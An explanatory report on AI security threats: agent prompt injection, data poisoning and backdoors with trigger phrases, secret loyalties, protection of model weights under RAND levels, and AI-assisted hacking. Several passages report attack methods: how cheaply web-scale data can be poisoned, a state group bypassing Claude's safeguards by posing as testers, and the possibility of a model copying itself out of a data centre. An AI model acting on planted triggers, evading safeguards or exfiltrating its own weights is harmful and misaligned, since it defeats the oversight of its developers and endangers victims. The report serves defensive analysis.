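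When a medical model reads scans from a hospital's own machines, outsiders may be unable to submit inputs or see its answers. The main dangers are accidental, such as a new scanner that produces slightly darker images. The most plausible attacker is an insider, such as someone at a clinic who wants an insurer to pay for unnecessary treatment. That person could send another patient's scan instead of computing a subtle change to the right one. Scanners that digitally sign their images and a record of who opened each file would help the hospital more than a model that gives up four points of accuracy, as in the example above. This changes if the developer offers the model to the public, because anyone could then practise attacks on it.

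An agent with access to someone's e-mail and bank account needs the strongest tests, because anyone can send it a message, the attacker can keep trying, and a single success may be worth thousands of dollars. A 1% failure rate on 10,000 messages would leave a spam filter's users with 100 advertisements to delete, but it would lead agents to make 100 fraudulent payments, and retraining them afterwards wouldn't recover the money.

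The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that the agent's developer shouldn't rely on the model to recognise every malicious instruction. Limiting what the agent can do is safer. For instance, the agent might read bills and prepare payments, while ordinary software blocks any payment to a new recipient until the user confirms it. This limit still works after an attack has fooled the model, provided the agent can't change the software or confirm the payment itself.

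### Poisoned data from outsiders

The attacks described so far change the model's input but not the model itself. An attacker can also interfere during training through data poisoning, which means altering the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The aim is often to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

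Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to training. The weakest attacker can only add data. A stronger one can change the developer's existing data, and the strongest can alter the learning algorithm. Outsiders can usually only add data, but doing so takes few resources.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could poison training data. Some large image collections contain only web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the pictures. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular collections for $60. In the one with 400 million images, that is about 40,000 pictures. Earlier research had found that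 0.01% can be enough for some attacks. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten collections in the study.

Carlini and colleagues assumed a relatively unskilled attacker, and RAND's amateur grade, OC1, covers attacks costing up to $1,000. The defence is also cheap, because the publisher of the list only has to add a hash for each picture, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Six of the ten collections adopted such checks. But a hash check also rejects a picture that its owner has innocently resized, and it doesn't protect against a picture that was already malicious when the publisher made the list.

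Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on more text. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

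The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An earlier study had assumed the attacker controlled 0.1%, which would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when Souly and colleagues poisoned a later stage of training, in which models learn to refuse harmful requests.

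It is less clear what 250 documents could do to a leading commercial model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than secretly sending out data, and that the models tested were far smaller than leading ones. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors in their newly trained models would survive safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

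They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, whereas an outsider has to get them past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much text planted on web pages survives collection and filtering. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant about 250,000 to get 250 through. That is a lot to write by hand, but a program that posts automatically could do it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, make a similar calculation for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The planted text would still be less than a thousandth of 1% of the total. Stricter filters can also remove good text, and one that wrongly rejected 1% of it would throw away a trillion tokens.

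At least one person has apparently poisoned a model's training data outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. In 2025 this gave users a way around the model's safety restrictions. An outsider has little control over whether the developer collects the text or what the model learns from it, so the method suits an attacker who is willing to try many times and doesn't need a particular result.

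### Insiders, states and secret loyalties

An insider can avoid much of this uncertainty. The data for the later stages of training are mostly private, and Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably check them less carefully than text from the web. An employee may also be able to read the filter's code and write documents that pass it, so a filter that forces an outsider to plant a thousand times as much text may create no extra work for the insider.

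Better inspection of the data may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which a language model failed to remove poisoned examples from training data, even though the experimenters had told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. The developer therefore also has to control who can change the data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring approval from more than one person, keeping the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and recording every change. They also recommend dividing the filters among separate teams and planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still catch them.

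These rules have to apply to senior managers too, because an executive may have the authority to override a control and a plausible reason for unusual access. The drawback of dividing the teams is that only a few people then understand the whole system.

A state can recruit an insider or break into the network, and may be able to replace the finished weights with a poisoned version. Banerjee and Aarne propose signing each saved version of the model and regularly comparing the running model's hash with the approved one. This is much harder during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare against. A matching hash also shows only that the model hasn't changed since its approval, so a model trained on poisoned data before then would still pass the check.

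| Attacker | What the attacker can change | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, from OC1 | Public text and images that a developer may collect | Hashes for listed files, filters, records of where data came from |
| Insider, OC3 | Private training data, filters and training code | Approval by several people, storage that nobody can overwrite, separate teams, planted test samples |
| State, OC4 and OC5 | All of these, and the finished weights | The same controls, plus signed versions, hash checks on the running model, examination of its internals and limits on its use |

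The attacker's most ambitious goal is what Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty. A model with a secret loyalty would work for the attacker in many different situations and hide that it was doing so, whereas an ordinary backdoor waits for a trigger. They judged that the models of the time weren't capable enough for this but might be soon, and they doubt that an outsider could produce such precise behaviour by planting text on the web. Testing the model's answers is unlikely to reveal either a secret loyalty or an ordinary backdoor. Examining its internal workings may be more effective, though attackers can design a backdoor to evade this too.

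Because no test can rule out a hidden flaw, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend precautions in case the model is compromised, such as monitoring its actions, running it in an isolated environment and giving it only narrow tasks. A government could also buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. Many of these controls slow developers down, so it makes sense to reserve the most burdensome ones for models that a state would want to corrupt.

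Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and leave out criminals because they can earn more from ransomware or stolen data. This reasoning is convincing for a model that only answers questions, but less convincing for an agent that can make payments, because a backdoor there could give criminals direct access to money.

Most companies don't train a large model from scratch. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of respondents said they took another organisation's model and trained it further, so an attacker who corrupted that model wouldn't have to touch their data. The driverless-taxi company may train its perception model on recordings from its own cars, which nobody can poison by buying old web domains, but it may well have started with a ready-made model. It can use a hash to check that it received the file the supplier published, but it can't easily check how the supplier trained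 the model, which is another reason to give the car a map of stop signs.

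## Protecting model weights from criminals and from states

The driverless-taxi company has to put a copy of its model in every car. Companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, can keep the weights in data centres and let customers use the models over the internet. This makes the weights easier to guard, but they are also worth far more. RAND cites estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million on training GPT-4 and that Google spent nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid that expense and could generate a thousand tokens of text for less than half a cent. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes an unprecedented concentration of value in the data centres that train such models, and predicts that both capable states and sophisticated insiders will target it.

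A thief who steals the weights also escapes the safeguards, because companies often block dangerous requests with separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on a company document, points out that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic puts broader filters on Fable 5 and offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5, the public model, would therefore also have Mythos 5.

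Once a model's weights leak, nobody can take them back. By 2024, RAND could cite one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND based its security levels on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Most of the others came from government, the security industry or independent AI research. The method had three main steps:

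1. **List the routes.** RAND found 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights. They include exploiting an old software flaw, bribing an employee, finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine and breaking in with guns. It left out attacks that don't help to steal weights, such as data poisoning.
2. **Score them.** The experts rated each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each of the five grades of attacker, OC1 to OC5. They revised the scores over several rounds and in workshops.
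3. **Place the controls.** A control against a route belongs in the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on that route.

For example, if a route scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, the controls against it would start at RAND SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists by judgement, because some controls depend on others and any control may fail.

A score estimates the chance that one operation could use the route successfully. It depends on whether the weakness is likely to exist, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only the basic protections of RAND SL1. If the route consisted of defeating a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, they assumed that the victim had that defence too.

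As with the IEC's levels, having every control on a list doesn't prove that an attacker would fail. RAND describes the lists as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard.

An attacker also needs only one of these routes, so a strong defence against one doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company can encrypt its main copy of the weights perfectly and still have them stolen because a researcher left a second copy on a test server.

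### From good habits to isolation

RAND's Security Level 1 (SL1) offers little protection against anyone but amateurs. The four higher levels differ most in whom the company trusts and how tightly it confines the weights.

| | RAND SL2 | RAND SL3 | RAND SL4 | RAND SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | Lone professional (OC2) | Gang or insider (OC3) | Routine state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
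| **Weights** | Encrypted, on servers only | On dedicated machines, behind a restricted interface | In isolated storage, with hardware limits on output | On a network with no outside connection, except for production use |
| **Staff** | Regular security training | Insider-threat programme, and several people's approval for sensitive actions | Occasional integrity tests, and no personal devices near the weights | Supervised access for everyone |
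| **Testing** | Outside reviews and rewards for reporting flaws | An elite outside team with access to designs and code | Staged attempts to smuggle out the weights | Active search for unknown flaws |
| **Independent layers** | No set number | Two | Four | Eight |

RAND's SL2 consists mainly of applying ordinary good practice everywhere. It doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

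At RAND SL3 the company must assume that an employee may be the thief. Most work with a model doesn't require reading the file that contains its weights, so researchers can send the model questions and collect the answers through an interface that doesn't let them copy the file. This also helps against an outsider who has taken over a researcher's account. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a patient attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Keeping the interface simple matters because such an attacker will eventually find a flaw in a complicated one.

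At RAND SL4, the company stops trusting software at critical points, because a state may have a zero-day for it. For example, an intruder who controls a server can switch off a software limit on how much data it sends out, but not a limit built into separate hardware.

Such a limit can be powerful because the weights of a frontier model are so large. The time needed to copy them is

time = size ÷ rate.

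If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief can copy them out in 27 minutes over an ordinary fast connection of 1.25 gigabytes a second. At one megabyte a second, the theft takes 23 days, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others said they would fail and severely harm legitimate use. Each side may have had a different system in mind. A research cluster can probably manage with a low limit. But a company that sends 400 bytes of text a second to each of a million customers needs a total output of 400 megabytes a second, which is enough to copy out the weights in 83 minutes. The company could spread the work over 1,000 machines, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit of 400 kilobytes a second. An intruder on one machine would then need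 58 days, but an intruder who controlled all of them could take a different part of the file from each and still finish in 83 minutes.

RAND SL4 also calls for confidential computing. Companies usually encrypt weights in storage, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them, and an intruder on the same machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing uses hardware to isolate the memory that holds the decrypted weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain in a paper on running models this way. It also produces a cryptographic proof of which program is running, so a key server can release the decryption key only to an approved program. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 RAND didn't consider the technology ready for production.

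At RAND SL5, the stored weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, and even authorised staff can't carry large amounts of data out of the room. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so an engineer may not plug in a laptop to diagnose a critical system that has broken. Lost encryption keys can't be recovered, because a thief could also use any recovery method. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach this level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national-security agencies.

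### How much the extra layers add

RAND doubles the number of independent layers at each of the last two steps. If an attacker has a probability q of defeating each layer, and there are k layers, the chance of getting through all of them is

qᵏ.

But the layers may share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch them all off. If c is the chance that the attacker finds and uses a shared weakness, the total becomes

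c + (1 − c)qᵏ.

The table assumes an attacker who can defeat any single layer half the time.

| Layers | No shared weakness | 5% chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 28.8% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 5.4% |

The last four layers make a break-in 16 times less likely if the layers have no shared weakness, but only halve the risk if they do. In that case, no number of further layers can bring the risk below 5%. A company with four good layers may therefore gain more by looking for weaknesses they share than by adding a fifth.

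### Routes that need a state

Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company can leave these routes open unless it expects attacks from states as well as from criminals and disgruntled employees. RAND warns that many companies may not have thought about these routes.

Some attacks on RAND's list, such as a military takeover of a data centre, are hard to imagine without a state. An intelligence service can get a backdoor into a widely used login product, as the NSA was suspected of doing with a random number generator. It can also keep a stock of zero-days and replace each one when a vendor fixes it, which is one reason RAND asks for four layers at RAND SL4. Protection against attacks that read the faint signals electronic equipment gives off also first appears at that level, so RAND probably didn't expect criminals to use them. The experts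 disagreed especially strongly about how feasible these signal attacks and large stocks of zero-days are.

Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that acts in secret. A company will find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government is willing to send in the police or the army.

Defending against intelligence services takes people who know how they work, and RAND SL4 requires a security team with that experience. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, writes that AI companies have begun recruiting from American intelligence agencies, reportedly including the CIA in OpenAI's case.

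### Two designs for the strongest attacker

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, because a company that discovers it needs a shielded data centre can't build one within a month. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. The task force wants those companies to be able to reach RAND SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

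The design puts one protected area inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet, and researchers can reach it only from guarded rooms. It contains weight enclaves, which hold every system that reads the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent the theft of the weights even if every other measure fails. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks.

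Where two sites exchange data over a cable, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so a flaw in one maker's product doesn't expose the traffic. The calculation above depends on this kind of independence. Anyone allowed into the protected rooms without an escort needs the highest level of vetting and has to work with a second person present.

These rules could severely disrupt the training of large models. Companies may want to train one model across several data centres, which must exchange enormous amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their output limit may make this impossible. They mention one speculative alternative, having the sites exchange results once a day by disk.

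The draft also depends on things that don't exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and the makers of commercial chips don't promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. Chip designs take years to change. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without access to government records, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious text in training data.

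A network without outside connections can't serve customers. The draft is mainly for a company whose models do AI research on their own, at a stage when that research may be worth more than selling access. Such a model could also try to copy itself out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues describe a model that does this as a distinct kind of insider, and expect many of the same defences to work against it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models.

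RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers the other half of the problem, running a finished model for users. It proposes purpose-built sites divided into strictly separate parts. Data would pass between the parts through diodes, which let it flow in only one direction, and engineers would formally verify the most critical components, as the makers of the seL4 kernel did.

RAND says that such a site can be built today with proven technology. Its 2024 verdict sounded much less hopeful, but protecting a trained model with fixed software and limited connections is easier than protecting a company that trains models and has to change its code every day. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

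### Ideas are harder to lock up than files

A rival who can't steal the weights may still be able to steal the methods for making them, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind would need 2³ = 8 times as much computing power as the leader for the same result, and could eliminate that disadvantage by learning the leader's methods. In practice the gain would be smaller, because researchers have published many of the best ideas.

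Limiting the rate of outgoing data does not protect research insights. At one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes of weights takes 23 days, but a page of notes takes a few thousandths of a second. Insights are also found in code, e-mails and on whiteboards, and researchers remember them when they change jobs or go to conferences.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes for stealing model weights. Most come from RAND's earlier list, and six are new, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing out a secret in casual conversation and learning it from a former employee. The experts they consulted thought even amateurs could use several routes that depend on the defender's mistakes. The experts also saw a growing danger in companies' own AI tools. For example, a coding assistant that can read every project may reveal one team's secrets to someone on another team.

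The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that no single person can betray all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight levels for the same five grades of attacker:

- **Insight level 1** adds little to the ordinary protections for weights.
- **Insight level 2** asks teams to share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- **Insight level 3** introduces formal compartments, bans personal devices from AI research and monitors employees for unusual behaviour.
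- **Insight level 4** encrypts each compartment separately. Employees have to report relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. They also have to take holidays, since a stand-in may notice something odd. The company may plant slightly different false information with different people to find out who leaks it.
- **Insight level 5** bans work from home, keeps anyone from belonging to two of the most secret compartments, and may require staff to live on site.

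Compartmentalizing secrets would be especially hard on AI researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas. If a company had ten secret methods and put each in its own compartment, nobody would be allowed to know both methods in any of the 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2).

A company can protect its weights and its ideas at different security levels. It might protect the weights at RAND SL4 but its ideas only at insight level 2 if it thinks spies are more interested in the weights. This is a reasonable way to save money, since a thief can use weights immediately but needs skilled staff and a great deal of computing power to use an idea. However, someone who studies stolen weights may be able to work out some of the methods behind them.

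### Is the highest level worth having?

In 2024, RAND's experts disagreed most about the security measures that slow down research. Some insisted that no company could protect its weights unless it limited access to a few dozen people at most. Others considered such a limit unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Interfaces that let researchers use a model without reading its weights would ease this conflict, because fewer people would need full access.

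The experts who spoke to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that security was needed and that strong security was expensive. They disagreed about whether strong security was worth the expense, which depends on how valuable the secrets are.

RAND's earlier disagreement was deeper. Some experts thought that RAND SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought that nothing would stop a top-priority state operation. Paying for RAND SL5 makes sense only if the truth lies between these opinions, because SL5 would be unnecessary if the first were right and useless if the second were.

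The case for RAND SL4 is easier to make, because even a leading state can run only a handful of top-priority (OC5) operations. If a company can stop routine operations, a state must use one of those few to attack the company, and the state may decide it needs the people elsewhere. This protection has some value even if the state would succeed whenever it tried hard enough.

### Whom the companies say they can stop

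The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. They must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers they expect. This makes companies' assumptions easier to compare, but the code sets no minimum on RAND's scale, so a company can sign it without promising to keep out an intelligence service. The code exempts models less capable than one that anybody can download, since a thief would gain very little by stealing them.

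Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. The 2025 versions recommend SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists types of control, such as layered defences and outside audits, without tying them to RAND's levels. Anthropic instead describes the attackers. The security standard it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees.

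Anthropic's August risk report also treats two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards: sophisticated insiders and states that use new combinations of zero-days, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The company said that neither its own security nor any other frontier developer's was good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.

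On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below RAND SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said neither had fully reached that level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security didn't match their warnings about AI, and that the law should require them to do more. Reuters could not confirm the report.

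Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious objection to any precise score, because many of the controls at RAND SL3, such as the interface to the weights and the programme for detecting disloyal employees, can't be seen from outside, so a reviewer could easily rate a company too low or too high. But the dispute is about whether Anthropic has finished preparing for criminals, so it doesn't affect the main finding. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop attackers it calls out of scope, and a company needs RAND SL4 to resist even the routine operations of a leading state.

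### Using a model without stealing it

An intruder can use a model without touching the file that contains its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key. Nobody took any weights, but the contractors used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

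These contractors were insiders at a supplier, which puts them in OC3. Encrypting the weights could not have stopped them, because they ran the model on Anthropic's own servers. Their access was temporary because the company could cancel the key, whereas a thief with a copy of Mythos Preview could have kept using it indefinitely.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can make a lasting, though usually imperfect, copy of a strong model just by being a customer. The method, called distillation, is to send the model a large number of questions, collect the answers and train another model to imitate them. The new model has its own weights, and its developer avoids much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers.

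According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) accuses seven laboratories in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu, of doing this since February. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and it can see the accounts that sent the questions but not what the laboratories did with the answers.

Most of the controls in RAND's levels protect the file that holds the weights, but distillation trains a new model on the original's answers, without moving that file. Suppose another developer wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. The text takes up about four gigabytes, or 0.2% of the size of a two-terabyte model, and it leaves through the channel that the company built for its customers. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $10,000, which is within an OC2 attacker's budget. Training a model on them costs more,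 but the developer does that on its own computers, where the victim can't see it.

RAND included distillation among its 38 routes. Its controls at RAND SL3 include a limit on how many answers one account can get and monitoring for suspicious questions. A determined developer can get around the limit by spreading the million questions over 10,000 accounts. That is only 100 per account, no more than an ordinary customer might ask in a week. The company then has to link the accounts, for instance through a shared payment method or similar questions.

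A stricter company could check every customer's identity, but a state or a large business can find people willing to open accounts for it. The company could also make the model's answers less useful for training, but honest customers would get worse answers too. Cutting the model off from the internet would work, but the company would then have no customers. Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos 5 by invitation only is a compromise. A rival would have to get into a small group of users chosen by the company, where an account that suddenly asked a million questions would be much easier to notice.

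## When AI gives weak attackers strong tools

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) without human help. Most scales for ranking attackers rest on the assumption that few people can do this. The Defense Science Board separates its lower tiers from its middle ones by the ability to find new flaws, and ISO/SAE 21434 adds as many as eight points to an attack's score if the attack needs experts. If a model supplies the expertise, someone with an amateur's budget may be able to carry out attacks that these scales associate only with a gang or a state.

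Scarce skill protects a system because few people have both the ability and the wish to attack it. Suppose that 10,000 people in the world could take over the driverless-taxi company's server, and that one person in 100,000 would like to. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is

10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1,

so there is probably nobody. If a new tool lets ten million people do it, the expected number is 100. Someone as persistent as the man who egged Waymos in Denver about 30 times would be far more dangerous with an expert's tools.

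### A spy agency's extra hands

The best-known early case involved a state, which already had experts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack organisations in September 2025. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing defences. Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own, and the group got into some of the networks.

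If a model does a share a of the work, the same staff can handle

1/(1 − a)

times as many operations, which is five times as many at 80% and ten times at 90%. A spy agency's main limit is attention, so this would let it pursue targets that it used to ignore. The real gain is probably smaller, because people still have to choose the targets and make use of what they steal.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* says that some security experts were sceptical of Anthropic's account. Outsiders can't easily check the 80-90% figure because Anthropic holds the records. The case is also weak evidence of what amateurs can do with AI, since the operators knew enough to turn a coding agent into a hacking system.

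### What novices can do

RAND ran a randomised trial with less skilled people for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, and half of them could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

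AI made little difference in the trial. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

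These results were out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same challenges on Claude Code, running Anthropic's early 2026 models. The people in the trial had up to eight hours but had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, whereas Claude Code could run commands, read the results and try something else. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. The researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

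The researchers operated the agent themselves, so this study doesn't show how many beginners could install it, get past its refusals and find a real victim. But it does suggest that the novices in the earlier trial failed mainly because they couldn't carry out the technical steps, which an agent now does for them. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on another's progress on the same machine, so a company that cleans up badly after one break-in may make the next one easier.

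### An expert's work for $168

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must complete many steps. AISI reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step range with weak defences, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range follows many of the best practices for protecting a company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range's designers did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

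| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its ranges before. The median cost of $168 is about a sixth of the $1,000 RAND allows for an amateur's operation.

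However, an amateur could not have gotten this result with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that version uses to limit hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. All twelve runs were also against the same network, so they show that the model can reliably break into that network, but not what share of real companies it could break into.

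Tests on real software and hardware suggest that the best models still have limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the highest category, "Elite".

### From a fix to an attack

When a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. Users remain exposed until they install the update. They used to have some time to do so, because turning a fix into an exploit took scarce skill in reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves from the program itself). Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into exploits without help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

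An attacker no longer needs a restricted model for this. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working exploits for six versions of the browser. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce.

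RAND's estimate for a way to run code through Chrome was 500 times as high. The two products aren't equivalent, because an exploit for an unreported flaw may work for years, whereas the Firefox exploits stop working once users update. But a criminal who can attack thousands of people in a few days may not need more time. The obvious remedy is to release each fix as soon as its code becomes public, though that may leave less time for testing.

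### How long a capability stays restricted

OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration keeps this capability from most attackers only until somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, held back the model's weights for only two weeks of safety testing.

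Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November 2026, matched a closed model from June on three ranges, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

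A defender can use this gap for planning. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so a lag of six to seven months would put a similar open-weight model in anyone's hands in May or June 2027. With the shortest estimate, four months, it would arrive in March. Let L be the lag, f the time it takes to find and write the fixes, and d the time it takes to install them everywhere. The time to spare is

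L − f − d.

Suppose L is six months and f is one month. If the taxi company can update every car within two weeks, it has four and a half months to spare. A heating plant that updates its controllers only during yearly maintenance may need twelve months to install a fix, so attackers could have up to seven months to use the flaw.

The lag is an average, and some skills spread faster than others. In July, open-weight models were about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks. Someone may also get access to a restricted model early, as the contractors who ran Mythos Preview did. A careful defender should therefore assume a lag of four months rather than seven.

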